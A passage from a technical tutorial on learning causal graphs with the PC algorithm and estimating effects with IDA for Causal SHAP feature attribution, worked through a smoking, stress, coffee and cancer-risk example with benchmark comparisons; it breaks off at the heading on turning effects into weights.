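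| What moves the outcome itself? | effects on the outcome, for example as do-Shapley values | a causal graph that includes the outcome | 4, 0, 0 |
| How can we stop the model from using coffee? | a new model without coffee, then its marginal Shapley values | a reason to exclude coffee, and a new test of accuracy and proxies | 4, 0, no coffee input |

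## Learning the graph with the PC algorithm

The PC algorithm infers a causal graph from a table of observations, or as much of the graph as the observations determine. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced it in 1991, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of the statistical tests it relies on. The name comes from their first initials. In a causal graph, if no arrow joins two variables, some set of other variables d-separates them. PC searches for such a set for every pair and keeps an edge only where it finds none. For the result to be correct, the data must include every common cause of two measured variables (causal sufficiency), and no effects may cancel exactly (faithfulness).

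### Removing edges from a complete graph

PC starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It tests each pair for independence, first with no other variables held fixed, then with one, then two, and so on. When a pair looks independent, PC deletes the edge and records the variables it held fixed, which are the pair's *separating set*. Each round tests only the pairs that still share an edge.

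Testing every pair given every possible set would take far too long with more than a few dozen variables, so PC holds fixed only variables that are still neighbours of one member of the pair. If the tests are correct, this restriction doesn't change the result, because two unconnected variables in a DAG are always d-separated by the direct causes of one of them, and direct causes are neighbours. The search ends when no variable has enough neighbours left to form a set of the next size. The undirected graph that remains is the *skeleton*.

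For data that follow a multivariate normal distribution, two variables are independent given a set exactly when their partial correlation is zero. This is the correlation that remains after linear regression has removed the influence of the set. An estimate from a sample is never exactly zero, so PC needs a threshold. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*, use Fisher's z-transform of the estimate $\hat\rho$ and keep the edge if

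$$\sqrt{n-k-3}\;\left|\tfrac12\log\frac{1+\hat\rho}{1-\hat\rho}\right|>\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2),$$

where $n$ is the number of rows, $k$ the number of variables held fixed and $\alpha$ the significance level. The right-hand side is 1.96 for $\alpha=0.05$.

These are the exact partial correlations for the smoking data, as an infinitely large sample would show them:

| Pair | Nothing fixed | One variable fixed | Both others fixed |
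|---|---|---|---|
| smoking, stress | 0 | | |
| smoking, coffee | 0.87 | 0.97 (stress), 0.71 (risk) | 0.92 |
| smoking, risk | 0.72 | 0.80 (stress), 0.024 (coffee) | 0.31 |
| stress, coffee | 0.44 | 0.89 (smoking), 0.16 (risk) | 0.84 |
| stress, risk | 0.43 | 0.62 (smoking), 0.15 (coffee) | 0.34 |
| coffee, risk | 0.82 | 0.56 (smoking), 0.78 (stress) | 0 |

PC removes the edge between smoking and stress with an empty separating set, because the two are independent without conditioning on any other variable. It removes the edge between coffee and risk only when it conditions on both smoking and stress. The four remaining edges connect smoking and stress each to coffee and risk.

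### Orienting the edges that remain

PC gets its first arrows from colliders. It looks for two unconnected variables with a common neighbour and checks whether the neighbour is in their separating set. If the neighbour were a cause of either variable, PC would have had to hold it fixed to separate them. A neighbour missing from the set must therefore be a common effect of the two variables, so PC draws an arrow from each variable to the neighbour.

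Smoking and stress have no edge between them but share two neighbours, coffee and risk. Their separating set is empty, so PC marks both neighbours as colliders, which orients all four edges. PC thus recovers the true graph without any information about time or biology. In this graph, coffee has no directed path to risk.

In larger graphs some edges are still undirected at this point. PC orients as many of them as it can with *Meek's rules*, named after Christopher Meek:

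- If A → B and B — C, and A and C are unconnected, then B → C. Otherwise B would be a collider that the previous step should have found.
- If A → B → C and A — C, then A → C. Otherwise there would be a cycle.
- If A — B, and two unconnected variables C and D satisfy A — C → B and A — D → B, then A → B. The other direction would force a cycle or a new collider.

The earlier chain from diet through body-mass index (BMI) to cardiovascular risk shows both the need for these rules and their limits. BMI is in the separating set of diet and risk, so PC can establish only that it is not a collider. The data fit diet → BMI → risk, risk → BMI → diet, and a graph in which BMI causes both of the others equally well, so PC leaves both edges undirected, however many rows it has. If the data also include sleep duration, which affects BMI and is independent of diet, then diet and sleep form a collider at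 BMI, and the first of Meek's rules gives BMI → risk.

DAGs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. According to Kalisch and Bühlmann, two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same colliders between non-adjacent variables. PC outputs a CPDAG, which represents all the DAGs in one equivalence class. An arrow in the CPDAG appears in every DAG in the class. An undirected edge points one way in some of these DAGs and the other way in the rest.

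### The same data with 800 rows

In the table, the partial correlation of smoking and risk with coffee fixed is only 0.024, although smoking is the strongest cause of risk. A value this close to zero is a problem in real samples. It is this small because, among people who drink the same amount of coffee, those who smoke more also have less stress, which lowers their risk by almost as much as smoking raises it.

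Ng and colleagues trained on 800 rows. In a sample of that size, an estimated partial correlation has to exceed about 0.07 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so PC would keep the edge between smoking and risk in only about one sample in ten. It would need about 13,000 rows to keep the edge in four samples out of five. PC deletes an edge after a single test that finds independence and never tests it again, so it can lose this edge even though smoking and risk have a partial correlation of 0.80 given stress.

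If that edge goes and the other tests come out right, the result is

$$\text{smoking}\rightarrow\text{coffee}\leftarrow\text{stress}\;\text{—}\;\text{risk}.$$

The learned graph correctly has no arrow from coffee to risk, but it also has none from smoking to risk. A method that takes credit away from features without a causal path to the outcome would therefore take it away from smoking, the main cause.

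Ng and colleagues report that PC recovered the correct graph from these data, but they don't state which test or significance level they used. They may have been lucky or supplied some arrows in advance. Their notation for the normal distributions is ambiguous, which could also explain the result. If the second parameter is a variance throughout, the critical partial correlation is 0.15, and 800 rows are nearly always enough.

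### What the consistency theorem promises

Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that PC finds the correct CPDAG with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of rows $n$ grows, under the following conditions. The data must be multivariate normal and faithful to a DAG. The number of variables may far exceed $n$, but may grow no faster than some power of it. The number of neighbours of each variable must grow more slowly than $n$. The absolute values of the partial correlations must stay bounded away from 1, and the smallest nonzero one, $c_n$, may shrink no faster than $n^{-d}$, where $d$ is below 1/2, and lower still if the number of neighbours grows. The probability of an error then shrinks as fast as $\exp(-Cn^{1-2d})$, where $C$ is a positive constant.

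The last condition is the one that matters for the smoking example. Faithfulness only requires that nonzero effects don't cancel exactly, and a correlation of 0.024 satisfies that. But under faithfulness alone, no sample size is large enough for every case, because a closer cancellation is always possible. The theorem also requires a suitable significance level. Kalisch and Bühlmann use $2(1-\Phi(\sqrt n\,c_n/2))$, which depends on the unknown $c_n$. For the smoking data with 800 rows, this is 0.73, at which a test would link two unrelated variables nearly three times out of four.

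Their simulations give a better idea of how PC performs in practice. With 2,187 variables, 300 rows and an average of 3.5 neighbours per variable, PC found 80 percent of the true edges and wrongly connected 0.12 percent of the unconnected pairs. Because there are 2.4 million pairs, that is about 2,900 false edges alongside the 3,100 true ones it found.

The PC algorithm's running time is rarely an obstacle. It grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, but the algorithm is fast on sparse graphs. In Kalisch and Bühlmann's tests on a 2007 desktop computer, it took at most 10 seconds for 100 variables and about 25 minutes for 1,000 variables with eight neighbours each. In Ng and colleagues' experiment on irritable bowel syndrome, PC took 0.26 seconds, while computing the attributions took 366 seconds.

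### Choosing the settings

**The significance level.** A lower significance level makes it easier for PC to delete edges, so the graph is sparser. A missing edge is a strong causal claim, so a strict level does not simply protect against claiming too much, as it does in most research. Kalisch and Bühlmann compared eight levels from 0.00005 to 0.1 in 70 simulated settings, with 40 repetitions of each. They measured error by the *structural Hamming distance* (SHD), the number of edges one would have to add, delete or turn around to get the correct graph. The average SHD was lowest at levels of 0.005 and 0.01. However, SHD counts all errors equally, and they may not matter equally to an analyst who plans to remove credit from features. Missing a real edge can cost a cause its credit, while keeping a false one may let coffee retain some credit that it would have had without any graph. This is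 a reason to try higher levels as well.

**The independence test.** Fisher's z detects only linear relations. If risk were lowest at a moderate weight and rose equally on both sides, weight and risk could have a correlation of zero, and PC would delete their edge in the first round. Kernel-based tests can detect such relations, but they are slower and usually need more data. The chi-squared test is the standard choice for categorical variables. *CasualSynth* (2026), a paper about generating synthetic data, uses it for those variables and Fisher's z for continuous ones. Neither test is made for a pair with one categorical and one continuous variable, so mixed data need a test designed for them.

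Converting categories to columns of zeros and ones causes a further problem. If one column marks men and another women, each determines the other, and the matrix calculation behind partial correlations breaks down. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, get around this by learning the graph twice, leaving out the first category of each variable in one run and the last in the other. They keep an arrow only if it appears in more runs than its reverse. (They use FCI, the relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes, but PC has the same difficulty.)

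With real, imperfect tests, the graph PC learns depends on the order in which it considers the variables, because each edge it deletes changes which neighbours are available for later tests. The order would make no difference if the tests were perfect. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples, shuffling the columns 25 times. Each run gave about 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared under every ordering, while about 2,000 appeared in at most half of them. When they used the graphs to rank the effects of genes on each other, some orderings did much better than a previously published ranking, but others did no better than guessing.

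Their remedy, *PC-stable*, updates the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round, so the skeleton no longer depends on the order of the variables. There is little reason to use the original version. The arrows can still depend on the order, and Colombo and Maathuis offer further variants that address this.

**Forbidden and required edges.** Most analysts already know some causal facts about their variables, such as that a lab result from March can't affect a diagnosis from January, or that a patient's behavior can't change their age. PC can use such knowledge if the software accepts it. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* compares six libraries on whether they accept it and whether they allow custom tests. In the smoking example, requiring just the edge smoking → risk solves the near-cancellation problem, and 800 rows are then enough to find the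 rest of the graph in most samples. Knowledge about groups of variables can also help. In *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025), users specify the causal relations between groups and the algorithm works out the details.

A graph can show which features affect an outcome only if the outcome is one of its nodes. Salgado and colleagues allow no arrows out of the outcome because, they argue, outcomes do not influence the predictors. This is sensible for survival on the *Titanic*, one of their two data sets, but it can be wrong for a diagnosis, because symptoms and treatments are often consequences of the disease. If arrows from disease to symptom are forbidden, PC cannot represent the true graph and could show a symptom as a cause of the disease.

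The node should contain the recorded outcome, not the model's prediction. Model B calculates its prediction partly from coffee, so coffee and the prediction have a partial correlation of 1 given smoking and stress. PC would correctly keep an edge between them, but that edge exists because of how the model calculates its prediction, so a doctor can't learn anything from it about coffee and cancer.

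### How errors spread and how to find them

In the irritable bowel data, PC has to test many pairs of variables with few observations. The training set has 294 patients and 31 features, which together with the diagnosis make 32 nodes and 496 pairs. (The 31 may already include the diagnosis, which would make 465 pairs, because the same table lists four features for the lung-cancer data, which have three inputs.) At the 5 percent level, PC treats any sample correlation below about 0.11 as zero. A true correlation must be about 0.16 for PC to detect it in four samples out of five. If none of the 496 pairs were related, about 25 would still look correlated in the first round. Later rounds can delete these false edges, but they can also delete true ones.

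An early mistake can affect edges other than the one being tested. Colombo and Maathuis give an example with five variables, in which the second separates the first from the third. Suppose a test wrongly finds that the fourth also separates them. If PC runs that test first, it records the fourth variable as the separating set. The skeleton is still correct, but because the second variable is missing from the separating set, PC wrongly treats it as a collider and draws two arrows into it. Meek's rules can then spread the error to more distant edges. Kalisch and Bühlmann conclude that the skeleton is more reliable than the directions, because each edge in it depends only on tests in its neighbourhood.

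Two of the variants that Colombo and Maathuis discuss address this weakness. *Conservative PC* checks all the separating sets it can find for the pair and orients the edges only if the common neighbour is in all of them or none. In the example, the neighbour is in two of the three sets found, so the edges stay undirected. The *majority-rule* version follows the majority of the sets and correctly rules out a collider. Both variants may return far fewer but more reliable arrows than PC-stable.

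Some errors are visible in PC's output. Two supposed colliders may require opposite directions for the same edge, which means that at least one test was wrong. The version of the R package pcalg that Colombo and Maathuis describe let the later collider overwrite the earlier one, which hid the conflict from the user. They suggest marking the conflict with a double-headed arrow. PC can also return a graph that corresponds to no DAG, because its undirected edges cannot all be given a direction without creating a cycle or a new collider (*Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, 2008).

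Most errors leave no such trace, so repeating the analysis is worthwhile. In a bootstrap, the analyst draws new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and runs PC on each. The analyst then records how often PC finds no edge, an undirected edge, or an arrow in either direction between each pair of variables. A hundred runs take little computing time. Reruns at different significance levels, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, show which edges depend on the threshold. Edges on possible paths from a feature to the outcome matter most because they determine whether the feature keeps its credit. If coffee is connected to risk in half the runs, a score of exactly zero for coffee implies more certainty than the data support.

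A stable result can still be wrong, however. In the smoking data with 800 rows, the edge between smoking and risk would appear in roughly 21 percent of bootstrap runs at the 5 percent significance level. Two variables whose true partial correlation is zero would have an edge in about 17 percent of runs, because resampling adds noise to what is already in the sample. The bootstrap results would therefore barely differ between the two cases. Raising the significance level to 10 percent would restore the edge between smoking and risk in fewer than one sample in five.

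Comparing the finished graph with the data exposes this error. In the wrong graph, the only path from smoking to risk goes through the collider at coffee, which blocks it. Smoking and risk should therefore be uncorrelated, but their correlation is 0.72. Anyone can run this check by listing pairs of variables that the learned graph separates and testing whether they are independent in the data. A few violations are to be expected by chance, but chance doesn't explain a correlation of 0.72.

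### Alternatives to PC

*Greedy equivalence search* (GES) compares whole graphs by a score that rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra edges. It repeatedly adds the edge that improves the score most until no addition helps, and then removes edges in the same way. Like PC, it returns a CPDAG and assumes no hidden common causes, but no single test can permanently eliminate an edge. On the smoking data with 800 rows, GES should usually find the correct graph. It first adds a false edge between coffee and risk. Once it has also connected stress to risk, adding an edge from smoking to risk improves the fit considerably. The false edge is then unnecessary, and GES removes it in the second phase.

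In simulations with normal data in the preprint *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm* (Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2008), GES found more of the true edges than PC but also drew more false ones. Of the edges PC drew, 91 percent were correct, a much higher share than for GES. GES is still worth running alongside PC, particularly when the sample is small and PC might miss a real cause. Edges that both methods find deserve more confidence, though the methods share assumptions and can make the same mistakes.

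*LiNGAM* (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can orient edges that PC and GES have to leave undirected. It assumes linear relations and noise that is not normally distributed. Under these assumptions, regressing the effect on the cause leaves residuals that are independent of the cause, while regressing the cause on the effect leaves residuals that still depend on the effect, and this difference reveals the direction. The difference vanishes when the noise is normal, so *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes full identification of the graph by LiNGAM as impossible in that case. LiNGAM would be the wrong choice for the smoking data, but a good one for the diet chain if the noise there were clearly skewed. Other assumptions, such as equal noise variances in a linear system, can identify the directions too, but Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) warn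 in *FoundCause* that all such assumptions are hard to verify.

FoundCause is one of a newer group of neural networks that are trained on simulated data sets with known graphs and then produce a graph for a new data set in a single pass. *TabCausal* (2026) presents another such network. These networks can combine several kinds of evidence about causal direction, but what they learn depends on the simulations.

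An expert's graph is preferable when there are few variables and their mechanisms are well understood, as with the robot arm in the previous section, or when the sample is too small for reliable tests. Another advantage is that others can dispute each arrow. Experts who know only part of the graph can add that knowledge to PC as forbidden and required edges.

Language models can propose a graph from the names of the variables alone, but the quality of these proposals is hard to judge. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions CausalGraphBench, which compares language models' proposals with curated graphs, and related work on building graphs with little or no data. It points out that these tests measure something different from learning a graph from numbers, because the answers can depend on what the names suggest. A model may also have read about a well-known test graph during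 training, so success on that graph is weak evidence that the model would do well on a hospital's own records. For now, a language model's graph is best used as a list of suggestions for an expert to check, because an arrow could merely repeat a common belief about coffee, the kind of error the causal graph was supposed to remove.

### How accurate are the learned graphs?

In *CausalArena*, the broadest recent comparison, Li and colleagues tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Of these, 1,000 had random structures with 10 to 100 variables, 100 imitated everyday processes, such as the effect of wildfire smoke on health, and 100 were built around scientific equations. The researchers gave each method 1,000 rows of observations and repeated every test five times. The table shows the average F1 and structural Hamming distance for selected methods. F1 combines the share of drawn arrows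 that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect score is 1. A lower structural Hamming distance is better.

| Method | Random structures | Everyday processes | Scientific equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control with random order | 0.28 / 218.0 | 0.25 / 93.2 | 0.20 / 108.3 |
| PC | 0.31 / 115.4 | 0.33 / 33.5 | 0.22 / 31.1 |
| GIES | 0.48 / 123.6 | 0.55 / 33.4 | 0.47 / 36.7 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 / 109.6 | 0.20 / 38.9 | 0.24 / 34.7 |
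| TabCausal | 0.50 / 93.6 | 0.42 / 36.1 | 0.47 / 29.5 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 / 80.8 | 0.63 / 26.8 | 0.52 / 33.4 |

PC's F1 score is barely higher than that of the control, which fits regressions in a random order of the variables. GIES scores much higher. It extends GES so that it can also use experimental data, and is essentially GES when there is none. PC scores low partly because the benchmark's scoring requires a direction for every edge, so an edge that PC correctly leaves undirected usually lowers its score. But GES also leaves edges undirected, so this can't explain the gap between PC and GIES.

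PC has a much lower Hamming distance than the control, mainly because it draws fewer edges. This is a weak result, because PC's average of 31 is in the same range as the distance for a graph with no edges. That distance equals the number of true edges, which is between 18 and 50 for the systems with scientific equations.

FoundCause has the highest F1 in all three groups in these tests, which were run by a team other than its developers. Li and colleagues still caution against taking such results at face value, because the simulations used for training may resemble those used for testing.

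On real data the correct graph is itself uncertain, and the results vary even more. Blöbaum and colleagues used 14 real and partly simulated data sets and report an average F1 of 0.449 for PC, 0.505 for GES, 0.516 for GRaSP (another search method) and 0.531 for their own FoundCause. They counted each undirected edge as an edge in both directions. *TabCausal* reports an F1 of only 0.18 for PC on 13 public data sets, which include protein measurements, monitoring data from an online shop and two physical laboratory systems. On those data sets, LiNGAM had the best Hamming distance and TabCausal the best F1. Neither comparison justifies relying on a PC graph without checking it. The two figures for PC are not directly comparable because the data and scoring differ, and both comparisons come from the developers of a competing method.

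The protein measurements are a standard test and come with a reference graph that biologists compiled. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* ran PC on 100 bootstrap samples of them. The average F1 was 0.50 when edge direction was ignored and 0.34 when it was counted. Fewer than a third of the arrows that PC drew were correct. The reference graph also contains a cycle, which PC cannot represent.

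These averages don't show where the errors fall, which matters for feature attribution because a wrong edge far from the outcome may do no harm, while one next to it can change every score. *CasualSynth* applied PC to data from ALARM, a well-known test network that models the monitoring of hospital patients. Counting false and missing edges, PC made 12 errors with 1,000 rows and still made 9 with 10,000. The errors were concentrated in a chain of ventilation variables that are almost copies of each other, and at outcome nodes with more direct causes than the four variables PC was allowed to hold fixed at once. The target of a prediction model can easily be such a node. Raising the limit lets PC use the larger sets it needs, but it then has to run more tests, each with less data behind it.

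## Estimating effect sizes when the graph is only partly known

Even a correct causal graph shows only which features affect the outcome, not how strongly. PC also leaves some edges undirected, and the size of an effect can depend on their direction. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann address both problems in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* with IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"), which estimates a feature's effect separately for each graph that the CPDAG allows and keeps all the estimates. Causal SHAP gets its effect sizes from IDA.

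### Adjusting for the parents

Suppose first that we know the whole graph. The effect of a feature $X$ on the outcome $Y$ is the change in expected $Y$ when somebody raises $X$ by one unit. To estimate it, IDA regresses $Y$ on $X$ and on the *parents* of $X$, which are the variables with an arrow into $X$, and takes the coefficient of $X$. If $Y$ is itself a parent of $X$, the effect is zero, because the graph has no cycles. The regression is a special case of a general formula,

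$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=x)]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,\mathrm{pa}]\,f(\mathrm{pa})\,d\mathrm{pa},$$

where $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for the values of the parents and $f$ for their distribution. With multivariate normal data, the expectation inside the integral is linear, so the effect is the same at every starting level of $X$. With other data it may vary, and a single coefficient can then be misleading.

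Adjusting for the parents of $X$ is enough to remove confounding because every confounding path enters $X$ through a parent, and holding that parent fixed blocks the path. All other paths leave $X$ along an outgoing arrow. Some follow the arrows all the way to $Y$, and these carry the effect we want to measure. The rest run into a collider downstream of $X$, which blocks them. Parents are never downstream of $X$, so holding them fixed doesn't block the causal paths or open the ones with colliders.

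In the smoking data, smoking and stress have no parents. Regressing risk on each of them alone gives effects of 2 and 1.2. Coffee alone would get a coefficient of 0.99, but its parents are smoking and stress, and with both in the regression its coefficient is 0. (In a sample of 800 rows it would typically miss zero by about 0.1.)

One regression on all three features would also have given 2, 1.2 and 0, but only because none of them affects risk through another. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann give an example where this condition fails. A feature $X_2$ raises both $X_1$ and $X_3$ by 0.8 per unit, and the outcome is $Y=2X_2-X_1-X_3$ plus noise. In the full regression $X_2$ has the largest coefficient, 2. Yet raising $X_2$ by one unit raises $Y$ by only 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, the smallest effect of the three. The full regression measures the direct effect, with the other features held fixed, while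 IDA measures the total effect. The IDA paper assumes throughout that features have equal variances, as these three do, so that effects per unit are comparable. With real data an analyst would have to standardise the features first, since a year of age and a gram of sugar aren't comparable units.

### One effect for each possible graph

PC could not orient the chain from diet through body-mass index to cardiovascular risk. Call the three variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$, and suppose that, in standardised units, the first link has a strength of 0.8 and the second 0.5. The three graphs that fit the data give these effects:

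| Graph | Parents of $X_1$ | Effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ | Parents of $X_2$ | Effect of $X_2$ on $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1\to X_2\to Y$ | none | 0.4 | $X_1$ | 0.5 |
| $X_1\leftarrow X_2\to Y$ | $X_2$ | 0 | none | 0.5 |
| $X_1\leftarrow X_2\leftarrow Y$ | $X_2$ | 0 | $Y$ | 0 |

IDA collects the results for each feature in a *multiset*, a set in which repeated values count. Here the multisets are {0.4, 0, 0} for diet and {0.5, 0.5, 0} for body-mass index. Outside knowledge can shorten these lists. If we know that cardiovascular risk does not change body weight, we can rule out the third graph. Body-mass index then has an effect of 0.5 in both remaining graphs, but diet still has an effect of either 0.4 or 0.

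We can sometimes tell the sign of an effect even when some edges are undirected. In the example with $Y=2X_2-X_1-X_3$, the data don't determine the directions of the edges between $X_2$ and the other two features, which leaves three possible graphs. The effect of $X_2$ is 0.4 in one of them and 1.2 in the other two, so it is positive in all three.

The *global* version of IDA lists every graph, which soon becomes impractical. In the original timings, it took 17.6 seconds on average with nine features. With 14 features, at least one run in ten had not finished after 48 hours. The *local* version uses only the feature's immediate neighbours. It treats each subset of the undirected neighbours as possible additional parents, and rejects a subset only if it would create a new collider at the feature. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann prove that every accepted subset belongs to at least one complete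 graph in the class. The local version therefore finds the same distinct values, and it took 2.8 seconds with 99 features. It does not count how many graphs produce each value, so diet's multiset becomes {0.4, 0}.

The lists can be short even in large problems. The same researchers applied the local version to 71 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* to find genes that affect its production of vitamin B₂. At a significance level of 0.01, 77.5 percent of the 4,088 genes had a single possible effect, and none had more than five. At a level of 0.5, the share with a single possible effect rose to 98 percent. This increase doesn't justify using the higher level, because the false edges it lets in probably produce false colliders, which then fix the direction of more arrows.

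### Reducing the multiset to one number

An attribution method needs one effect per feature. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann use the smallest absolute value in the multiset. If the CPDAG is correct, the true effect is at least this large, so a high value is good evidence that the feature matters. They ranked the bacterial genes this way, taking the median over ten bootstrap samples, and found about 200 promising candidates for genetic modification. Only one of their top ten genes was also in a lasso regression's top ten.

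Causal SHAP uses mean effects. For diet the mean is 0.13, which is not the effect in any of the three graphs. Taking the mean treats every graph as equally likely, which the data don't support. A value may appear in many graphs only because edges elsewhere can point in many ways. The mean also depends on the version of IDA, and for diet the local version's multiset has a mean of 0.2. According to the IDA paper, the local mean is typically not a consistent estimate of the global one, although in its simulations the two versions estimated the mean absolute effect about equally well.

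Ng and colleagues attach a mean effect to each edge, multiply the means along every path from the feature to the outcome, and add up the paths. Averaged over all three graphs, the effect is 0.27 for the edge from diet to body-mass index and 0.33 for the edge from body-mass index to risk, so their product is 0.09. If the average for each edge includes only the graphs in which it points the right way, the product is 0.4. Ng and colleagues do not specify which average they use. Multiplying along paths is also correct only if the edge weights are direct effects, and IDA returns total effects. In the example where $X_2$ has a total effect of 0.4, if we used that number for the edge from $X_2$ to $Y$ and then added the two indirect paths, we would count those paths twice and get −1.2. The original IDA avoids this problem because it gets the total effect from a single regression, without multiplying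 edges.

However, the smallest absolute value would not be a good replacement for the mean in Causal SHAP. It is a cautious choice for claiming that a feature is a cause, but not for taking credit away from one. Diet and body-mass index both have a minimum of zero, so weighting by the minimum would remove all credit from both, even if the first graph is true. Removing a feature's credit is justified when the *largest* absolute value is close to zero. Coffee meets this condition in the correct graph, where its only possible effect is 0, but diet does not, because its effect could be 0.4. Where the minimum and maximum differ much, reporting both is more honest than choosing a number between them.

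### When the graph is wrong

From 800 rows, PC is likely to learn the wrong graph, smoking → coffee ← stress — risk. IDA's regression still gives smoking an effect of 2, because the graph correctly shows smoking with no parents and the regression doesn't require a directed path from smoking to risk. Stress has two possible effects, {1.2, 0}, because its edge to risk could point either way. Coffee has an estimated effect of 0.

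The IDA paper describes an optional change that sets a feature's effect to exactly zero if the CPDAG allows no directed path from it to the outcome. If the graph is correct, this removes the small errors that regression leaves in coffee's coefficient, but if the graph wrongly omits smoking's path to the outcome, smoking's effect is also set to zero. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann expect the change to help when there are many rows relative to the number of variables and to do harm otherwise. Causal SHAP has the same weakness because it multiplies along paths, so a feature without a path to the outcome gets zero.

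Errors in the edges next to the feature affect the plain regression too. If PC missed the edge between stress and coffee, IDA would adjust only for smoking and estimate coffee's effect at 0.96, almost as high as with no adjustment. A hidden common cause can distort the estimate in a similar way even when every independence test gives the right result. The usual standard errors for a regression coefficient don't account for such mistakes, because they take the choice of parents as given. One response, Causal Stability Ranking, combines IDA with repeated subsampling and favours features that rank high consistently across subsamples.

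### Changing several features at once

IDA estimates the effect of changing one feature at a time, and these effects can't always be added. If diet affects risk only through body-mass index, raising both by one standard deviation raises risk by 0.5, not by 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, because diet has no further influence once body-mass index is set. This matters for causal Shapley values, whose value function sets whole coalitions of features. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extends IDA to simultaneous interventions. The extended method, joint-IDA, suits questions about combinations, such as a change of diet together with a weight-loss drug. *Inference for Individual Mediation Effects and Interventional Effects* (2018) offers a related method, MIDA, for estimating how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate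 variable.

*Estimate Collapsibility of Causal Effects in Completed Partial DAGs* (2026) describes a more recent variant that first reduces the graph to a smaller part containing the feature and the outcome, then adjusts only for parents within that part. This can make the regressions smaller, but the method still returns an effect for each graph in the class, so it does not resolve the ambiguity about diet.

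### Testing the estimates on yeast

*Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (Maathuis et al., 2010) reports the best-known test of IDA against real interventions. Maathuis and colleagues ran IDA on the activity of 5,360 genes in 63 samples of yeast with no genes knocked out. They then compared its predictions with about 1.2 million effects measured in separate experiments, which had disabled 231 genes one at a time. IDA's ranking identified the largest effects much better than rankings from the lasso and the elastic net, so adjusting for each gene's estimated parents captured information about interventions that those regression methods missed.

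The size of that success depends on the definition of a true effect. In *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016), Meinshausen, Hauser, Bühlmann and colleagues call the yeast result rather sensitive to this choice. In a larger data set, with 160 samples of unmodified yeast and 1,479 single-gene deletions, the share of gene pairs that qualify varies widely with the definition. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) counts an effect as real if the deletion pushes the other gene's activity into the top or bottom 1 percent of its normal distribution, and 9.2 percent of pairs qualify. *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (2021) requires a value outside the whole range seen in unmodified yeast, and about 6 percent qualify. The 2016 paper requires the activity of both the deleted gene and the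 affected one to fall outside the range of all other measurements, including those from other deletions, and only about 0.1 percent qualify.

IDA did poorly on the larger data set even under the most generous of these definitions. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, only two of IDA's eight strongest predictions were correct, and random guessing would get two or more right about one time in six. The paper's own method, which looks for relations that stay the same in normal and altered yeast, got six right. It had an advantage because it used data from deletions of other genes, while IDA used only data from unmodified yeast. But a version of IDA that took its graph from GIES, which also uses the deletion data, still got only two right. Eight predictions are very few, and the researchers chose that number because their method had produced eight significant results.

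The two findings are compatible because a ranking can contain many more real effects than expected by chance and still be unreliable in its first few entries. *Inference for Individual Mediation Effects and Interventional Effects* recommends using such predictions to decide which experiments to run first, where a wrong prediction wastes one experiment and the result reveals the mistake. Feature attribution has no such built-in check, so an error in the estimated effect of coffee or smoking carries over into the explanation.

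## Computing Causal SHAP, and what its formula does to the scores

Causal SHAP combines the graph from PC, the effect sizes from IDA and the trained model into one score per feature. It uses the graph to determine how to fill in unknown features, much as causal Shapley values do, and to set a weight by which it multiplies each feature's score. The weights, which are new, produce the zero for coffee and also cause most of the problems described below.

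### Filling in unknown features along the graph

To calculate $v(S)$, Causal SHAP sets the known features to the person's values and then draws a value for each unknown feature, causes before effects. A feature without parents gets a random value from its own column in the data. A feature with parents gets a draw from a normal distribution, whose mean comes from a linear regression on the parents and whose standard deviation comes from the residuals of that regression. The model makes a prediction for the completed case, and $v(S)$ is the average over $M$ such cases:

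$$v_c(S)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f\bigl(x_S,\tilde{x}^{(m)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde{x}^{(m)}_{\bar S}$ stands for the values drawn in round $m$.

Suppose we know only that the example person smokes 7 units. The method draws a stress level from the data, then draws coffee consumption from a normal distribution with mean 2·7 + stress and standard deviation 1. Model B's average prediction for these cases is 20, the same as in the earlier causal Shapley calculation.

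The two agree because the relations in these data are linear, with normal noise. On other data the regressions are an approximation, sometimes a poor one. A draw from a normal distribution can give a gut bacterium a negative abundance, or a yes-or-no symptom the value 0.4. The model then makes a prediction for a patient who cannot exist, which drawing along the graph should help to avoid.

Ng and colleagues found that the accuracy measure in their test hardly changed once $M$ exceeded 64, but a single person's scores are more sensitive to $M$. Model B's predictions have a standard deviation of 4.7 across the population, so an average of 64 draws typically differs from $v(\emptyset)$ by 0.6, when there are only 4 points to divide among the example person's features.

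### Turning effects into weights

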